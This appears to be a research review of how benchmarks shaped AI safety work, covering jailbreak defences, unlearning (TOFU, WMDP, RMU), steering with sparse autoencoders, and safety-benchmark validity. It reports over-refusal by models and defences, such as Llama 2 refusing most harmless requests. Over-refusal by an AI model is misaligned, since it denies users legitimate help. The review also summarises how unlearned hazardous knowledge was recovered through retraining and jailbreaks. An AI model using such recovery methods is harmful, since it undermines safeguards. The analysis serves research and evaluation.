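The two models with the lowest average attack success rates in HarmBench's first evaluation were both versions of Llama 2. When Chao and colleagues tested Llama 2 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, it refused more than 60%, while Vicuna refused 9%. Some of these requests are borderline, but much of Llama 2's apparent robustness probably came from a general tendency to refuse. JailbreakBench flags a defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, so it catches only the most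 extreme cases.

Ordinary tests of ability don't reveal the problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences that add protective text to the prompt, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of questions in science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, they raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to 20.6% and 28.3% respectively. Similarly, the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers on production traffic gives little idea of how often they refuse toxicologists or crime novelists, whose questions are rare in that traffic and often sound dangerous.

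Papers on defences now commonly report both the attacks a defence misses and the harmless requests it refuses. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses AdvBench and HarmBench for attacks and XSTest for refusals, and *TERM* (2026) plots eight defences by attacks stopped and harmless requests refused. But XSTest can lose its value as a test once developers train on it. Zou and colleagues included it in the training data for circuit breakers, so they measured refusals on real user conversations instead. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on those conversations from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

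### The same mistakes as with images?

In 2023, Jain and colleagues thought the defences that worked for language models might be the opposite of those that had worked for images. Input filters and rewriting, which had failed for images, looked promising for text, while adversarial training, which had succeeded for images, looked impractical. They warned that better attacks on text could change this, and that happened fairly quickly. The first good results had mostly reflected weak attacks, as they had for the image defences that later failed against stronger ones.

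Chao and colleagues cited this history and warned that reused attack prompts show only the minimum damage an attacker could do. But they had no equivalent of AutoAttack for language models. A program that needs little compute can find weaknesses in image models better than any person can, but *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of tuning and routinely do worse than human experts. A benchmark can easily standardise the requests and the judge, though testing a new defence convincingly may still take months of skilled human work.

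## What did shared tests do to unlearning and steering methods?

Most defences against jailbreaks try to stop a model from using what it knows. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge, so that a successful jailbreak has nothing to extract. Steering edits a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Both fields adopted influential benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, with very different results. In unlearning, the WMDP benchmark came with a new method that other researchers then tried to improve. In steering, a popular method looked much worse on AxBench than simply telling the model what to do.

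### From deleted records to TOFU

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. When a person asks a company to delete their data, a model trained on that data may still reproduce it. The ideal solution is to retrain the model without the data. Some early methods reduced the retraining by splitting the data among several smaller models, so that only one had to be retrained after a deletion. Others were mathematically proven to work for simple models. Large language models are too big and slow to train for most of these methods, so researchers turned to approximate ones, which have to be tested to see whether they work.

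*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, built from 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The team invented the authors so that no model could have read about them before. A model first learns about all 200 and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, but in a trial version they were too similar. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and many of their books had "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. The team fixed this by choosing birthplaces, birth years and other details in advance.

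TOFU measures forgetting with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model has retained the answer. A very high ratio is also a problem, because an unusually low probability for the correct answer shows that someone has tampered with the model. TOFU therefore uses a statistical test to compare the ratios with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors, and takes the p-value as the score. A score below 0.05 means that the test has detected a difference between the two models. A separate score, model utility, combines nine measurements of the knowledge the model should have kept.

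Maini and colleagues tried four basic methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the correct answers less likely. When the model had to forget two authors, none of the methods reached a forgetting score of 0.05 out of 1. With more authors, some models scored well on forgetting but lost much of their other knowledge or produced gibberish. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 on the two-author task.

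### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning of dangerous subjects instead of private facts. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. Experts removed sensitive material, so the questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous information but safe to publish. A model that has forgotten the subject should score about 25%, the same as guessing, and do as well as before on general tests.

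The team also released a method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which replaced an earlier one they had developed for the benchmark. RMU trains the model to minimise

average over hazardous text of ‖h_new − c·u‖² + α · average over ordinary text of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one layer of the original and retrained models. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the first term pulls the activations on all hazardous text toward (6, 8), whatever its topic. Later layers then receive large, meaningless signals they can't process. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Circuit breakers, the jailbreak defence, have the same two aims.

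Li and colleagues compared RMU with three existing methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench tests conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unchanged | 63.7% | 44.0% | 7.33 | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 1.00 | 44.7% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 5.48 | 40.7% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 1.43 | 51.2% |
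| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 7.10 | 57.1% |

RMU came close to the ideal result, and it did about as well on two larger models. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because RMU was designed to erase whole subjects, while most earlier unlearning methods were meant to erase particular examples or facts. RMU also removed too much. The model's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so it lost introductory virology along with the dangerous kind.

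Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, broke the original version of a larger model in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500. However, they tried GCG on just two prompts. They also acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers.

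### Small changes to the questions

TOFU and WMDP spread quickly. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 31% used at least one of the two benchmarks. Some papers relied on WMDP alone, although its creators had warned that this could give a false sense of safety.

Thaker and colleagues then made small changes to the tests, the kind ordinary users might make by accident. In TOFU, they asked about two authors at once, one the model should have forgotten and one it should remember. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors often refused to answer either part. With ECO, a newer method that uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, the model sometimes answered both. Gradient ascent, which looks weaker on the standard test, was the most stable of the three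 methods they tried.

WMDP replaced one wrong answer in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The correct answer was still there, and the unmodified model generally did slightly better than before, but the RMU model fell close to chance. It had apparently learned to break down whenever a word from the hazardous texts appeared, which is what the loss function rewards.

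The shared tests also showed that simple shortcuts can earn high scores. A filter that refuses to answer when it finds the name of an author the model was meant to forget gets at least 99.7% of TOFU's questions right in all three versions, although the model has forgotten nothing. On WMDP, ECO's classifier had picked up on the word "college", which the testing software inserted before many of the harmless questions. Without the inserted phrase, its accuracy was 37%, worse than a coin toss.

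### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

A model that declines to answer may still hold the knowledge in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to find out:

1. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts.
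3. They retrained the model on four-fifths of them.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining never mentioned.

Retraining the model on some of the facts couldn't bring back the others if the method had erased them, but it might if the method had only trained the model not to state them.

Retraining restored most of the facts that models had supposedly unlearned. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, a version of gradient ascent that also protects other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. They used historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already gets 25%. If the original scored 60%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score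 of about 53%, or roughly four-fifths of the knowledge above chance. That is still far too much for a method meant to delete information. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model released by the WMDP team, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation.

The result was different when Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays and made it forget them shortly afterwards. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. In TOFU, too, models learn about invented authors just before they have to forget them. A good TOFU score may therefore overstate how well a method would erase something a model learned in its original training, though the evidence comes from a single set of invented birthdays.

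RMU did not survive testing as a way of deleting knowledge. Its inventors could reply that they never promised protection against retraining, because a company that keeps its model's weights private can apply RMU last. This reply has some force, but Deeb and Roger also cite a study in which people got hazardous information out of an RMU model with hand-written jailbreaks, which require no access to the weights. Deeb and Roger's own test can detect remaining knowledge, but a model might pass it while still storing each fact in a different place.

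### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Both benchmarks remained standard despite the criticism. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes WMDP as a specialised standard for hazardous knowledge. The latter paper also builds on RMU. It keeps the idea of disturbing activations but criticises RMU for doing so indiscriminately, and proposes targeting the activations that carry the hazardous knowledge. This could reduce the damage to the model's knowledge of subjects like virology, but it wouldn't necessarily solve the problem that Deeb and Roger found, since a more precise disturbance can also hide knowledge without deleting it.

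*K-Bench* (2026) tests thirteen methods on language models that work as agents. Some change the model's weights, and others leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering the prompt or the activations. *K-Bench* notes that the methods that change weights rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test reveals whatever knowledge is left. The methods that leave the weights alone preserve general ability but may also leave the knowledge intact. Researchers in 2026 thus still face the question of whether the knowledge has been removed, which RMU's inventors raised about their own method in 2024.

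### Sparse autoencoders and difference-of-means

Steering requires a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, such as baseball or politeness. Adding that direction to the model's activations should make it talk about baseball or become more polite.

Difference-of-means is probably the simplest way to find one. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on both, and subtracts the averages:

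w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction w is (2, 0). To steer the model, the researcher adds αw to each activation, where α sets the strength. This takes little computation, but it works only for a concept the researcher has already thought of.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without being given any concepts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands:

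z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Most numbers in z are zero, and the function σ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z), so the dictionary has to reproduce x accurately while using few entries, which are called features. Afterwards, another language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a short label for it. By 2024, many researchers hoped that these features would let them understand and control a model.

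### AxBench

Until 2025, nobody had compared these methods on a large scale with ordinary ways of controlling a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did so for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Its concepts came from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features, which might seem to favour sparse autoencoders. Methods that learn from examples received 144 texts per concept.

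In the detection test, each method must recognise texts that contain the concept. Its score is the probability that it rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary requests while the method pushes it toward the concept. A language model then gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that omits the concept gets 0.

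| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-of-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

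Prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, was the best steering method. Its lead was larger on the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07. Difference-of-means had the highest score for detecting concepts, though the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly from it. Sparse autoencoders detected concepts less well than even a classifier that only counts words, which scored 0.914.

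The result revived difference-of-means as a baseline, but mainly for detection. At steering, difference-of-means beat sparse autoencoders in only about 59% of comparisons, and its score of 0.239 out of 2 was poor. The best method for editing activations was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It learns one direction for both detection and steering from labelled examples.

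Sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were mislabelled. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled texts to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many features were evidently useful despite their bad labels. The steering score did not improve, so mislabelling explains much more of the failure at detection than at steering.

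In March 2025, two months after AxBench appeared, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had trained the autoencoders that AxBench tested. Its main reason for the change was its own experiment, in which simple linear probes recognised users' harmful intentions better than sparse autoencoders did.

### The reply from defenders

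Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench understated how well sparse autoencoders can steer models. They matched features to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by subject. A feature active mostly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the websites' topics, the features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original test, but they still did worse than prompting.

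This is good evidence that some features work well for steering. It doesn't show that a researcher can pick any concept and find a feature for it, which is closer to what AxBench tests. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that best fitted a label, while Wu and colleagues sampled from a long list. The new labels were also simpler, and they improved prompting as well. When Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random features with the old labels, the results largely matched the original ones.

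They also question whether prompting is a fair baseline, since the developers trained Gemma to follow instructions. This objection is weak for anyone who just wants to control a model, because the training is already done, but it matters more for research. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in products, though they argue that it helps confirm what a feature represents.

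A related defence is that sparse autoencoders are meant for discovering concepts. AxBench gives every method a concept by name, so it doesn't measure whether a method can find concepts nobody had thought of. Someone checking a model for unknown problems can't use difference-of-means until they know what to look for. Wu and colleagues recognise this difference and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. But this defence needs separate evidence that sparse autoencoders are good at discovery.

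Researchers also used sparse autoencoders for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) fixes selected features at set values to suppress hazardous knowledge, and tests this on WMDP's biology questions. It presents the method as easier to interpret than RMU, whose changes are spread through the weights.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders on several measures, including how well a few features can classify texts and how accurately a language model can describe the features. Designers of new autoencoders use it to show that theirs are better, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that it often doesn't distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones.

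Chanin ran six of the tests on the same sparse autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. Some scores hardly changed. But targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing features harms only the intended concept, was much noisier. On one setting, the average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise. On another setting, scores on this test and a related one fell during training, so a barely trained autoencoder scored higher than a fully trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

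The other tests could distinguish very different designs but were poor at telling similar ones apart. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, the rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.08. On many of the measures, a different variant ranked first in each of three training runs. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, while its original version used five. Noise may therefore have led researchers to adopt some sparse autoencoders that were no better than earlier ones and to overlook real improvements, which makes it harder to know how good the method could be.

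### Why the two benchmarks had different effects

WMDP and AxBench each introduced a new method that outperformed the methods most similar to it. AxBench also tested prompting and fine-tuning, which don't require any understanding of a model's activations, and these performed best. WMDP compared its new method, RMU, only with other unlearning methods, so its results didn't show whether something simpler would be enough.

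Thaker and colleagues later filled this gap with a plain classifier that blocks hazardous questions. On questions it had not seen, the classifier reduced WMDP biology accuracy to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%, and kept virology accuracy at 49.4%. It did worse on cybersecurity, at 39.8%, and had the advantage of training on other questions from the same benchmark. Even so, RMU would have looked less impressive in 2024 if it had been compared with this classifier.

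Neither simple method is a full replacement. Anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the classifier, and a user may be able to override a prompt with a jailbreak. AxBench doesn't include an attacker, so prompting's score doesn't reflect this weakness. WMDP scores likewise don't measure how much knowledge an attacker could recover by retraining the model, although a method that truly deleted knowledge would do better than a classifier against that attack. RMU kept its high WMDP score after Deeb and Roger had shown that retraining could recover the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

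## How much of the change was the benchmark's doing?

After Safety Gym, researchers had good reason to stop treating CPO as the best algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. Most image defences lost their credibility in the years around AutoAttack's release, and Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority two months after AxBench. The benchmarks may have caused these changes, but the timing also fits other explanations. The methods may have been failing anyway, or cheaper computing power may have helped competing methods. Researchers may also have left the subject to work on language models, or followed an influential laboratory that changed direction.

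An ideal test would compare two similar fields, only one of which adopted a benchmark, but such pairs are rare. The closest substitutes are two older episodes in AI that historians and participants have described in more detail.

### Speech recognition in the 1980s

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the first episode from interviews and archives. In 1985, DARPA had only a small budget for speech recognition, which it considered a risky investment. Allen Sears, who managed the programme, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods.

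The 1987 contest compared two speech recognition systems. Carnegie Mellon University's system relied on hand-written rules, while the company BBN's used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states and estimates its probabilities from recordings. BBN won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the Markov model won clearly.

Linguists who preferred theory had dismissed Markov models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. Two contests largely settled it, even though they were scored by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignores meaning and idiom. This is good evidence that a shared test can change minds.

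The evidence that DARPA's test caused the rise of statistical methods is weaker. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* dates their arrival in speech processing to the mid-1970s and describes dramatic advances since then. Computers had also become fast enough, and digital recordings plentiful enough, to train such models. Statistical methods were therefore already on the rise before DARPA tested them.

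Funding also complicates the question, because the winner of the contest got the grant. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember DARPA's earlier grants as "patient money" that came without required results. They recall benchmarks spreading through their field in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as statistical models were displacing rules. One credits a DARPA director who took office in 2001 and demanded metrics. In both accounts the tests came with a funder who insisted on them, so we can't tell what the tests would have done alone.

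### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

The second episode is the ImageNet contest of 2012, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. A neural network called AlexNet beat every other kind of method, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Neural networks had been out of favour for years, and according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine learning researchers had considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant.

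Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and might still not have accepted it. The method carried a stigma, and overcoming it took a striking result on a test that everyone understood. This is one participant's opinion, but the mechanism is plausible.

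The rival explanation is computing power. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable weights, while LeNet had about 10,000. AlexNet's designers could train a network that large because they used graphics processors. ImageNet was the test, but it also helped make a neural network's success possible by supplying 1.3 million labelled photographs, far more than academic researchers had ever had.

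Neural networks were improving on other image datasets and on language at around the same time, so they would probably have won acceptance without ImageNet. ImageNet most likely made it happen sooner.

### Did the other methods really fade?

Koch and Peterson also estimated how quickly papers on five approaches to AI were appearing, by searching about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for related keywords. Deep learning took off in 2013, and they write that the other approaches "effectively faded away" afterwards.

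Eriksson and colleagues, who summarise this work, date the change to around 2014 and say the older approaches faded rapidly. But the number of papers on those approaches stayed roughly level. Their share shrank because the field as a whole was growing so fast.

Koch and Peterson attribute part of the change to benchmarking. If a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, the safest career move is to improve the current best method slightly. They also blame the cost of data and computing power, which shifted influence to large technology companies, and those companies preferred the predictable gains of larger networks.

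The history of AI benchmarks suggests that they were not enough on their own to narrow the range of methods. Between 1987 and 2012, AI researchers used benchmarks heavily, yet decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all remained competitive. Limited data and computing power kept their scores close, and methods could still earn credit in theory and peer review for qualities such as simplicity and efficiency. The range narrowed when deep learning could turn extra computing power into accuracy much better than the other approaches. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks favoured deep learning by rewarding accuracy, and deep learning was so opaque that researchers had trouble judging it in any other way.

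RobustBench fits this pattern, since its leaders gained most from more images and more computing power.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks

A different benchmark might have produced a different winner. Dehghani and colleagues tested this by recalculating existing results with different sets of tasks. On SuperGLUE, six different models could come first depending on which four of the eight tasks were counted. Almost 60 of the 70 possible selections gave top-three rankings that differed from one another.

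They found similar instability elsewhere using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

| Benchmark | Methods compared | Tasks | Average correlation between one task's ranking and the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB (images) | 32 | 19 | 0.60 |
| RL Unplugged, Atari games | 7 | 46 | 0.49 |
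| RL Unplugged, simulated control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 |

A correlation of 0.49 means that a typical game puts about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as the overall ranking. Some of the VTAB tasks had a negative correlation with the overall score, so models that ranked low overall tended to do better on them. On Long Range Arena, which tests efficient Transformers on long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks. Dehghani and colleagues list four rankings that each leave out one task, and the winner changes in two of them.

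These numbers show that the choice of tasks can determine which model ranks first when scores are close. Many of the models in the SuperGLUE analysis were variants of the same Transformer design, so small changes could reorder them. AlexNet's lead was much larger, and so was the gap in safety violations between CPO and the Lagrangian methods in 2019. Recalculating scores also can't show what researchers would have done next. A different winner on SuperGLUE might have redirected the field, or researchers might have kept using Transformers because the design suited their hardware and software. Dehghani and colleagues recognise this second kind of luck, which an earlier essay called the "hardware lottery".

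### What happens without a shared test

The same paper warns that a field with no agreed benchmark can have an "illusion of progress", because researchers tend to find test conditions that suit their own methods, sometimes without realising it. There is direct evidence of this bias outside AI safety. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) cites a survey of seven leading computational science journals, in which papers that proposed a new method very often ranked it best in their comparisons, and none was negative about it. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) therefore treats such comparisons as informal and trusts neutral studies more, since their authors have no new method to promote.

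Safe reinforcement learning before 2019 had this problem, and so did jailbreak research in 2023. Without shared tests, the inflated claims in both fields would probably have lasted longer. But a public benchmark can still favor some methods over others. HarmBench, WMDP and AxBench each came with a new method from the same team, and that method did well on the test. The stronger evidence came later, when other groups used the benchmarks or tried to break the methods.

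Shared tests can also make a surprising success credible. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite protein structure prediction, where researchers have run a regular challenge since 1994. A program that clearly outperformed all earlier methods in that challenge helped earn John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in 2024.

### Why do some safety benchmarks win?

A benchmark can influence a field only if people use it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that popular safety benchmarks share. They collected 31 language model benchmarks on jailbreaks, hallucination (confident false statements) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. They believe these are all the qualifying benchmarks released between November 2022 and November 2024. For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics.

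Adoption, measured by citations per day, correlated most strongly with the prominence of the best-known author, measured by the h-index (the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each). The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

Two researchers spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks, with a limit of four hours per benchmark. Benchmarks with code they could run also had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but the difference was not significant for benchmarks whose code needed repairs first. Tidy, maintainable code had no significant link with citations.

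The study compared working code with no code, and could not establish a difference between working and broken code. It also doesn't show that releasing code brings citations. Careful researchers may produce both working code and better benchmarks, and famous researchers may attract attention, do better work, or both. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations and report only correlations.

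Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without modification, or 44% of the 27 that had a public repository. Those that worked took about two hours on average to set up and run. Benchmarks had no more citations per day than the other papers in the study, although they were more popular on GitHub. The average safety benchmark is therefore not especially influential, and the few that are widely used are exceptions.

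### A catalogue of 195 benchmarks

Those exceptions are rare. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and classes only seven as popular, meaning they have become community standards or have strong citation records. The busiest year was 2023, with 57 new benchmarks, about four times as many as the year before.

With so many tests, two papers can report the same measure but define it differently. Some benchmarks define attack success rate as the raw share of successful jailbreaks, while others count each attack strategy only once or grade how severe the answer is. A "safety score" can mean that a model leaked no forbidden information, or it can be a weighted average of medical safety ratings. Solanke gives many such examples but has not measured how common they are across the catalogue.

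This fragmentation weakens the claim that benchmarks determine which language-model defences survive. Image defences faced one standard attack, AutoAttack, on a few standard datasets, so a bad result was hard to avoid. The inventor of a jailbreak defence can choose among dozens of tests, and a method that fails on one may do well on another. A single jailbreak benchmark is therefore probably less likely to eliminate a method than AutoAttack was.

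### Maintenance

Upkeep also affects which benchmarks and methods last. Solanke counts 137 of the 195 code repositories and 96 of the datasets as stale. A stale dataset may still be usable, since a finished list of questions may not need updates, but code that depends on other software can stop working even if nobody changes it.

In 2023, OpenAI released a version of its Python library that was incompatible with older programs. Chu and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories used the library, and six of these had not dealt with the change properly. The two testers repaired the code in different ways. Both versions ran, but each contained undocumented changes, so two papers that name the same benchmark may have used slightly different tests.

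Safety Gym aged in a similar way. OpenAI archived its code, which depends on an interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo, and that interface has had no support since 2021. The tasks survived because Ji and colleagues rebuilt them for Safety-Gymnasium. Their code also kept CPO and the Lagrangian methods easy to run, which probably helped these baselines last, though no one has measured how much.

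*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) supports the general idea with evidence from another part of machine learning. It reviews research on SMOTE, a technique for data in which one category is rare. After a software package called KEEL offered dozens of ready-made datasets, the share of studies that used fewer than ten real datasets fell from 64% to 4%. By contrast, fewer than one study in ten uses a scoring measure that a paper with more than 5,000 citations recommends for such data. The review argues that practices spread when a tool makes them easy and peer reviewers come to expect them. This explanation fits the timing, but it is an inference from a trend.

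Records of adoption also need upkeep. Chu and colleagues relied on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and hosted leaderboards, and they knew of no other systematic tool for matching papers with code. The site closed in 2025, which makes it harder to repeat their study or trace which methods researchers used.

### Which changes in safety research did benchmarks cause?

The causal evidence is strongest for CPO, because its inventor credited Safety Gym with his own change of direction. That doesn't show why other researchers moved on. OpenAI, an influential laboratory, built the benchmark, ran the comparison and announced the result, so the effect of the benchmark is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's reputation.

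Much of the first wave of change in image defences happened because the defences were already failing. Carlini, Wagner and others had broken many prominent ones with their own attacks before AutoAttack or RobustBench existed. AutoAttack made such failures much easier to find, and the low scores it produced for dozens of published models were its own contribution. RobustBench mostly recorded and organised what the attacks had established.

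The move to language models may explain why RobustBench had no entries from after 2024 when Bunzel checked. Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and five of the people behind RobustBench went on to build JailbreakBench. These facts make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how many researchers switched or whether they would otherwise have kept improving image defences. For safe reinforcement learning, there is even less evidence either way.

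AxBench probably influenced Google DeepMind's decision less than the dates suggest, since the team relied mainly on its own experiment. Benchmarks also aren't the only reason some methods faded. Attainable utility preservation had technical problems, and certificate-based methods grew even though Safety Gym suited them badly.

Citation records could help separate these explanations, but no published study seems to follow individual safety methods before and after a benchmark appeared. Simple counts would be misleading anyway. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that most of the citation differences it examined came from the age of the papers. CPO's citations could also keep rising long after researchers stopped building on it, because every new paper that uses it as a baseline cites it.

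## Does a better benchmark score mean a safer system?

Choosing safety methods by benchmark score makes sense only if the scores measure safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after, and there are several ways to check it.

Suppose a licensing office uses a written test to measure how safely people drive. The test has convergent validity if its results agree with other measures of safe driving, such as a road test. It has discriminant validity if its results agree less closely with measures of something else, such as reading ability. Without it, the test may fail safe drivers who read poorly. The test has predictive validity if people with high scores later have fewer accidents.

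Researchers have recently run convergent and discriminant checks on many safety benchmarks, but they have run almost no predictive checks, which matter most to the people a system affects.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. Their method has three steps:

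1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores on which the models differ most. This sum is the model's capability score. With two tests and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, a model that is one standard deviation above average on the first test and two above on the second gets 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2.
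3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, counting higher safety scores as safer, and calculated the rank correlation.

The capability score explained about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and the team treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
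|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models on hard reading tasks | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
| HarmBench requests with GCG | Resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
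| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were highly correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report its higher scores and describe them as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photographs, and PGD attacks are both used to measure the robustness of image classifiers. Scores on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while scores under PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.42.

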